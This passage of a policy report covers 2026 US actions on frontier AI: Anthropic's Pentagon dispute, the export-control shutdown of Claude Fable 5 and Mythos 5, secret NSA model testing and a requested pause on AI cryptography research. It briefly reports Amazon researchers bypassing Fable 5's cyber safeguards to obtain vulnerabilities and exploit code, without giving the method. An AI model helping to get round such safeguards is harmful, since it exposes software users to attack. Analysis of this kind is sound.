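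Many contractors may decide not to use Claude at all. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise them to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A company that cannot easily prove which of its teams used Claude on a military project may find it safest to ban the model everywhere. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Only some of them are in force, so the actual loss should be smaller. Even so, a developer with fewer civilian customers might well have given in to the Pentagon.

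Anthropic accepted the loss of military business and kept both limits. The government still wanted its technology, which made the threat to stop buying less convincing. In April, according to news reports cited in the California case, the NSA was starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then defending its exclusion of the company in court.

The Defense Production Act, unlike the supply chain statutes, can compel a company to supply the government. Hegseth threatened to use the act but chose the supply chain statutes instead, so no court has decided whether it can force a developer to drop a contractual limit or to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain tasks. Forced retraining would be the greater intrusion, because the government would be ordering a company to make a product that it does not yet sell.

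In this dispute a security agency acted before any civilian regulator, as the claim about exemptions predicts. But the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on its own use of Claude, and it never tried to keep the model from civilian customers. Its authority came from the 2018 law, not from the exclusion in OMB's memoranda. That law gives the power to agency heads in general, so the health secretary could use it against a supplier of hospital software. When the government did force Anthropic to suspend access to a model in June, it used export controls.

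Where OMB's rules do not apply, a supplier's contract can be the most specific public limit on how an agency uses AI. Anthropic's usage policy was such a limit for a while, but it was fragile. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it would have learned of a breach only if someone leaked or admitted it. A customer that dislikes a limit can also look for a supplier without it. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks.

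Memorandum 11 makes it riskier for the next supplier to ask for such a limit. It came in the same week in early June that the Pentagon reaffirmed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). The memorandum does not mention usage policies, and a contract clause cannot itself switch a model off. But a right to cancel the contract after a breach might still count as a "capability to prevent use", and the agency that wants to use the model would decide whether it does.

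## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude left Anthropic free to sell its models to everyone else. But on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, the company had switched both off for all its customers. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to take a commercial AI product, rather than hardware, off the market.

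### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that block requests related to cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it is a plausible example of a strategically decisive model.

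Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies mostly on unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic had told the US government the launch date several times and met no objection.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

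Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to a source at the company, a government caller then gave Anthropic 90 minutes, starting at 1 p.m., to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that the caller did not describe. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

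News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg wire story, quotes the letter. Lutnick required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

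Anthropic cut off Americans in the United States, though Lutnick had not ordered it to, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models.

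### How each model came back

Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown and head of public policy Sarah Heck led the company's side of the talks, which took place at the Commerce Department and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The Miami Herald describes the choice of Brown and Heck as deliberate, because chief executive Dario Amodei had clashed with the administration in public.

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply it to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", which in export control are the risks that a product ends up with someone other than the approved user. The permission also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, according to Semafor's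 *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The organisations therefore did not have to separate their staff by nationality.

Another letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July.

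Anthropic announced the same day that it had also restored access to Mythos 5. That model had never been on general sale, however, and the company was still coordinating with the government on when other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign, could have it. Lutnick's letter had ended the licence requirement, so Anthropic seems to have been coordinating voluntarily.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. The law firm Steptoe lists coordinating future launches among the conditions. When Lutnick announced the outcome, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No US statute requires a developer to have a model approved.

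### The dispute over the safeguards

The fullest public statement of the government's concern came from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein (2026) relates in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

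Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had obtained some software vulnerabilities and code showing how to exploit one of them. It then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried on the exploit reproduced it, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

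Anthropic has the stronger argument about this bypass, because its tests are specific and the government has published nothing to contradict them. Officials could still reasonably worry about the next one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the filters kept the public from using Mythos-level capabilities, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually bypass such filters entirely. But every developer's safeguards have this weakness, and the government restricted only Anthropic.

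Anthropic made a modest repair, training a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

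### From a 2018 statute to a worldwide shutdown

The order depended on four legal steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through detailed regulations.
2. Under those regulations, BIS can inform a single company, in private, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation.
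3. The regulations treat some transfers inside the United States as exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in California, this "deemed export" counts as an export to that person's home country.
4. A company that goes ahead without the licence risks penalties.

BIS had used these letters before, mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) finds the breadth of this order unprecedented, because earlier letters concerned particular customers.

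Lutnick's choice of legal provisions made that breadth harder to defend. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that he cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order, however, applied equally to a Canadian programmer. He also cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That section suits a broad order better, but it too covers only exports.

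### Whether a prompt from abroad is an export

People use Fable 5 by sending a question to a computer that Anthropic rents or owns and reading the answer. They never receive the model's weights, so they cannot run their own copy. Four invented users show how much depends on this:

| User | Why the letter mattered to them | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| A French engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco who handles the weights | Deemed export to France | Strong |
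| An Indian student in Boston who uses Fable 5 on its website | Deemed export to India | Weak, unless answering a question "releases" the model |
| A programmer in Toronto who uses it over the internet | Export to Canada | Weak for the model, arguable for its answers |
| An American lawyer in San Jose | None; Anthropic could not check her nationality | No restriction applied |

The Harvard Law Review essay uses BIS's own earlier positions to argue against the order. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself release it, and it has also classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that if handing over object code is not a deemed export despite this possibility,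 giving access to a hosted model should not be one either.

Rozenshtein also cites the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House would have had little reason to pass it if existing law already covered remote use.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could invoke an exception for widely disseminated software. That argument is less convincing because it conflicts with the main one. If users never receive the software, Anthropic has hardly disseminated it.

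### The case for the government

Export controls have long covered intangible technology and software. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer's analysis, describes a frontier model as exactly the kind of dual-use capability that the system exists to govern. No court required the Commerce Department to defend its interpretation, so the more detailed arguments come from lawyers trying to anticipate it.

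The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. One argument is therefore that if Mythos 5 told a user in another country how to build such a tool, the answer might itself be an export. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. It would justify blocking dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. To defend the broader restriction, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers, which was the point in dispute.

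The department could also cite distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. This is the government's best practical argument, because distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without anyone outside the company obtaining the weights. It is weaker as an interpretation of "release", since a few ordinary conversations transfer almost nothing.

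A court might well have upheld the order for foreigners who could access the models' weights and struck it down for ordinary users. The government's other options also had flaws. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services for Russia, but it bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

The only known challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It had built its platform on Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the complaint alleged that the government had gone beyond what three laws allow: the 2018 Act, the emergency powers statute behind most sanctions, and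 the general law on how agencies make decisions.

Anthropic did not join the suit and publicly thanked the administration for working with it. It had practical reasons for restraint, since it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts and had filed confidentially to go public weeks earlier.

Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after access returned. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge has ruled on that question or on whether using a hosted model is an export. A challenge to any future order of this kind could also end without a ruling, because the government can lift the order before a court decides.

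### The White House, the Pentagon and the NSA

Several news reports say the White House took part in the decision. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Jassy met Bessent and White House officials, the officials decided to cut off access, and President Trump then approved the decision. Axios describes the White House as having sent the letter, though Lutnick signed it.

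Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Lutnick's letter came less than a day after Amazon's call, and no public record shows that CAISI studied Amazon's findings in that time.

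Kessler also testified that there had been no interagency review. The Defense, State and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. The Pentagon therefore had no veto over the order, and nothing public shows that it asked for one. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order afterwards as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, but this does not show that he had a part in it.

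There is no public evidence that the NSA requested the order either. The agency used Anthropic's models. Nextgov, which published Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), also reported in June that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5, and connected this to the supply chain dispute. The loss of access fits poorly with the idea that security agencies had the model pulled to keep it for themselves. One official did give Axios a reason related to the agencies' work, saying that any model at or above the level of Mythos should go through the administration first so that the national security apparatus could harden its defences. Intelligence officials may have shaped that view in private.

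### Was the order retaliation?

The suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic rests on circumstantial evidence. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in March, the June order applied to no other developer, and Hegseth welcomed the order as a vindication. Rasser, who wants Congress to create a security review agency for AI, writes that an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor.

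Other facts count against retaliation. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's investors, officials first asked the company to act voluntarily, and the government lifted the order in under three weeks. An official told Axios that no competing model had reached Mythos's level. Retaliation is possible, and the lack of an explanation in Lutnick's letter is a reason to suspect it, but no document or testimony made public so far establishes it. It is also unclear why Amazon went to the government instead of settling the matter with Anthropic.

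### A security power that no AI law created

No national security exemption played a part in the order. The United States had no general AI statute that could contain one, and the exclusion in the budget office's memoranda concerns systems that federal agencies run. Lutnick's authority came from a trade law that Congress passed in 2018, before commercial models of this kind existed. Whether that authority was valid did not depend on how any AI law treated national security.

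Few rules constrained how he used it. He did not have to publish the order, consult other departments or point to even an apparent breach of the law, which the European Commission would need for interim measures. Anthropic could only apply for a licence from the department that had issued the order, or sue.

The Commerce Department, which acted in this case, is a civilian department with security powers. Its action supports part of the claim about exemptions, since the state did intervene on security grounds once a model became powerful enough. But under that claim, a security agency would intervene, and the documented decisions here were made by the Commerce Department and the White House.

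The order also made the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, then ten days old, look less voluntary. S&P Global reports that Kessler, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate, said any company staying outside the scheme had now seen that BIS could restrict its models. The Congressional Research Service describes the scheme as stopping short of formal licensing, but a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partially returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners.

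Export law is poorly suited to controlling a model's domestic use. It restricts what foreigners may receive, and Americans lost access to both models only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that verifies nationality could comply with an identical order and keep selling to Americans, including any who intend to use the model for an attack.

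## The NSA's classified model tests and its request to pause cryptography research

The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, twice took a leading role in 2026 without a statute like the one the Commerce Department could cite when it required Anthropic to get a licence for two of its models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, put the NSA's director in charge of deciding when a model is capable enough at hacking to warrant government testing before release. By the autumn, according to several news reports, the agency had also asked AI companies to pause their research on breaking encryption.

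### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of the order, published in full as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the testing scheme. Officials had 60 days to create a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to choose the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination, but the wording leaves it unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model.

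The American threshold depends on what a model can do, whereas the EU's depends on the amount of computing used, which a developer can check for itself. The American threshold should cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking, but a developer cannot know whether its model meets the threshold until it asks, because the tests are secret.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with officials.

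Suppose a company wants to release its new model to five banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. Over the summer, it would ask whether the model is covered. If so, federal testers could examine the model throughout September, and the company and officials would agree on which banks get early access. The order sets no waiting period before the November launch and no penalty for refusal, so a company could skip every step without breaking any rule in it.

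| Task | Who leads | Who is only consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Create the tests and the framework | The Treasury, the NSA (acting for the defence secretary) and the cybersecurity agency CISA (acting for the homeland security secretary) | The White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; the Commerce Department, through its standards institute, NIST |
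| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, others from the Pentagon |

The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA as the lead agency for the tests and the Treasury as the lead for the framework. The Commerce Department has a say in how the scheme works, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it on the threshold. The scheme therefore depends on a security agency's technical judgement, while two civilian departments share responsibility for the rest.

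Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, so the disclaimer did not stop the Commerce Department from imposing an export licence on Anthropic ten days later. Section 5 also rules out any right enforceable in court, so a developer that felt forced to wait for approval could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

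### The agreements with the Commerce Department

The government was already testing models before release. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after launch. On 5 May 2026, CAISI, which is part of NIST, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

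These agreements were also voluntary, but a civilian body ran them. Executive Order 14409 added a secret threshold set by a security agency and gave the government a role in choosing a model's first users. That role matters most commercially, because a bank or software company with early access can repair its systems before its competitors do.

The order also seems to have reduced what the public learns. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect. The article also describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much of the work the public sees. CAISI still tested Anthropic's safeguards during the June shutdown, and AI companies later reported their progress in cryptography to both CAISI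 and the NSA.

### A finished framework that the public cannot read

A White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 3 August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed companies the next day, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House had no plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

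The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether a developer that joined could still share a model with a foreign government. The last question matters to allies such as the UK, whose AI Security Institute had already lost access to Anthropic's models once, in June.

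Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a published test would show attackers what the government worries about and let developers train their models to score below the threshold. But the order classifies only the testing process, not the framework. A document explaining how long a review takes or how officials choose trusted partners would not help attackers.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the framework reportedly does not identify the companies it covers, the criteria it uses or the trusted partners. This is hardest on small developers. Semafor notes that a company left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join a framework it had not read. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

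### Licensing in practice?

Critics on the right and left have called the scheme a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by a commentator at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, describes the order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

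In response, the administration points to the order's disclaimer, and officials were still calling the framework voluntary in August. Their legal argument is strong. Just Security argues that the president would have needed a statute, either an existing one or a new one from Congress, to create a mandatory permit, and that the courts would have stopped an attempt to create one without it. The order does not rely on an existing statute.

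The critics' claim is about practice, and their evidence is mixed. The Foundation for American Innovation cites the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and the restricted launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The shutdown came from export law, so it shows what the Commerce Department could compel but is weak evidence about the order. GPT-5.6 is the better example. OpenAI confirmed in June that it was limiting the launch under pressure from the administration, but added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026). No known legal order required the limits, and the framework did not yet exist.

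*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the critics more support. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models, and he attributes the rejections to the administration as a whole, so the rejected models could include the two that the Commerce Department restricted in June. If officials have turned down other models and the developers have complied, those developers need permission to release their models, whatever the order calls the process.

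### The autumn accord and the task force

In the autumn, the White House kept section 3 and added two arrangements alongside it. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

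A White House task force then adopted its charter on 15 October, with 120 days to recommend how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. This puts a security official in charge of the work on future policy, but neither the accord nor the charter is a statute that could let him stop a company from releasing a model.

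### What the NSA asked the companies to do

Encryption protects bank payments and government messages with mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. A model that found a shortcut to solving them would let its owner read traffic that others thought was safe. Few abilities would so clearly give a decisive strategic advantage, and none is closer to the NSA's traditional work.

Talks between the companies and the administration began in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

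The New York Times reported the NSA's request on 3 December. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. A Reuters story, reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had also paused. Reuters' two anonymous sources said that Google's research had almost stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

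It is unclear what the pause covered, but on 30 November Anthropic still released papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some newer encryption standards. The papers included a theoretical attack. That work may have predated the pause, or the NSA may have cared mainly about encryption already in wide use.

On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

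OpenAI and Anthropic responded in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The new post-quantum standards did not have these weaknesses, and the companies planned to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

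The companies did not mention the NSA's request or announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to their findings, would withhold their methods, and were adding safeguards to prevent their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. An internal model that refuses such work can't do much of the research the NSA reportedly wanted to stop, so the safeguards may have part of the effect of a pause.

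Reuters' sources said the NSA had also shared proposed rules with the companies that would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do, and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them.

A first look would put the NSA in an awkward position, because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. A flaw in common encryption is useful to its code-breakers until someone fixes it. The NSA's public warning on 2 December is some evidence that it put protection first this time. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. But outsiders could not check whether the agency had held back other flaws.

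### Would a pause help?

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people cannot prove a code will never be broken, so they come to trust it because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. If the experts stop trying, the code is no safer, and its users know less about how safe it is.

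Goldwasser accepts that researchers who find a dangerous flaw should withhold the details while others fix it, and she welcomes closer coordination with security agencies. She objects to slowing discovery itself, because mathematical results cannot be kept within one country or a few companies. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument does not depend on it. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their joint statement.

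The strongest argument for a pause is that it leaves no results to steal if secrecy fails. AI companies also differ from the scattered academics of earlier decades in that only a few have the models and computing power for this work. If rivals are far behind, a delay gives banks and governments time to change their encryption.

The available estimates are evidence against a long pause. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. OpenAI and Anthropic, which know about the flaws and have unusually skilled staff, expect their migration to last into 2027. Most organisations will take longer. A pause could therefore cover the whole migration only if rivals are further behind in cryptography than in AI generally, which is possible. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert,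 told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research themselves.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research. He described encryption as a special case because of the government's strong interest in it. Someone could agree that the government should decide and still think, as Goldwasser does, that it is making the wrong decision.

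### What the Invention Secrecy Act covers

The American law that comes closest to letting a security agency silence a private inventor is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. It works through patents:

1. An inventor files a patent application.
2. The Patent Office, which is part of the Commerce Department, shows applications that may affect national security to the defence agencies.
3. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent.
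4. The order lasts up to a year, and the commissioner can renew it for as long as the agency considers it necessary.

An inventor who knowingly breaks such an order risks up to two years in prison. The inventor can appeal to the Commerce Secretary and claim compensation. The Act gives defence agencies real power, since the commissioner must act once an agency has reached its conclusion.

The Act would have been little use to the NSA in 2026. Its procedure covers only patent applications, and a company cannot normally patent a mathematical weakness in someone else's code. Even where the Act applies, it restricts disclosure but does not stop an inventor from continuing to work.

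The other available laws have gaps too. The presidential order on classified information lets the government classify only information that it owns or controls or that someone produces for it, which excludes a discovery that a company makes on its own computers with its own money. Export rules control some tools for defeating encryption, so the Commerce Department could plausibly require a licence before Anthropic shared unpublished know-how with a foreign employee. That requirement would have a firmer legal basis than the June order had for ordinary chatbot users. But export rules generally exclude published information, and the Commerce Department, not the NSA, administers them.

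A direct ban on research or publication would also raise First Amendment problems. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised that the arms export rules of the time were unconstitutional insofar as they required people to get a licence before sharing privately developed ideas about cryptography. The government has a stronger case for restricting the release of a working tool for breaking into banks than for restricting a theorem, but a model's output may contain both.

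### George Davida's cipher and voluntary review

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a device that encrypts data. In the spring of 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office sent him a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act. He risked prison if he discussed his work with an unauthorized colleague. The government withdrew the order within about two months, after the university protested and newspapers took up the case. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, received an order that spring for a voice scrambler, and the government withdrew it later that year.

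The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion, arguing in public that open research on codes could harm the country and inviting academics to discuss it. The American Council on Education, a universities' association, convened a study group, which in 1981 recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask them to change or withhold something, but they could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that restraints on research were unnecessary and would damage the field.

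In Davida's case, the government had a valid statute and a signed order, but public pressure still forced it to retreat. Many researchers cooperated with the review scheme even though it had no penalties. They also continued to publish, and open cryptography grew into the field that now protects online commerce.

Under the 2026 framework, as under the review scheme, developers volunteer to show their work to the NSA first. But refusing can be harder for an AI company in 2026 than it was for a professor in 1981, who risked little by saying no. The company may sell to the Pentagon, employ foreign researchers affected by export rules, and want the administration's goodwill for its next launch. It also knows from the June shutdown how quickly the Commerce Department can act.

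### If a company had refused

If Google had told the NSA in November that its cryptographers would continue their work, no publicly known law would have let the agency fine the company or order them to stop. The agency could have asked the Commerce Department to use its export powers, or asked the defence secretary, to whom the NSA's director reports, to reconsider Google's contracts. Either way, another official would have had to act, under a statute whose limits a court could examine. Much of the NSA's influence over companies comes from those officials' authority.

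The rest of the NSA's influence comes from its expertise and the companies' voluntary commitments. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the people and skills both to test the strongest models and to handle a sudden encryption crisis. A company that has found a flaw in the internet's encryption has good reason to want the agency's advice. In December, Clayton called on the companies to act responsibly, citing the commitments they had made in the voluntary September accord.

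This kind of influence works only on those the government can persuade or pressure, which excludes a Chinese laboratory or a mathematician with no government contract and a publicly available model. It is also hard to challenge in court. The Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that officials can violate the First Amendment through informal threats, but someone has to sue and show that a request was a threat. A company that agrees with the request, or doesn't want to quarrel with the government, will not sue. Its researchers, who were frustrated by the pause according to Reuters' sources, would struggle to bring the case themselves.

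The proposed clearances could turn part of the NSA's influence into legal authority without a new statute. If the companies agreed to do sensitive cryptography under government contracts, the government could classify the results, and a cleared researcher who published them could face prosecution. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work. The NSA would have this authority only over researchers whose employers had accepted its terms, so a competitor that refused would face no new restrictions.

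## US state laws and the bills before Congress

The NSA's role in model testing comes from a presidential order, and its influence over cryptography research comes from persuasion. California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, have passed statutes on frontier models that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Congress has enacted nothing comparable, but three proposals there would each create a federal regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model.

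### Federal security work under California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has no blanket exemption for military or intelligence uses, but several narrower provisions keep the state out of federal security work.

One exemption in California's SB 53 is in its definition of catastrophic risk. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing such risks. These are, roughly, risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the air force used a model to plan a lawful strike that killed sixty people, the developer would not have had to assess that risk beforehand. It would still have to assess the risk that the same model escaped and attacked a hospital by itself. The exemption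 therefore depends on the source of the risk, and the law still covers the model whoever uses it. SB 53 does not specify who decides whether a federal activity is lawful.

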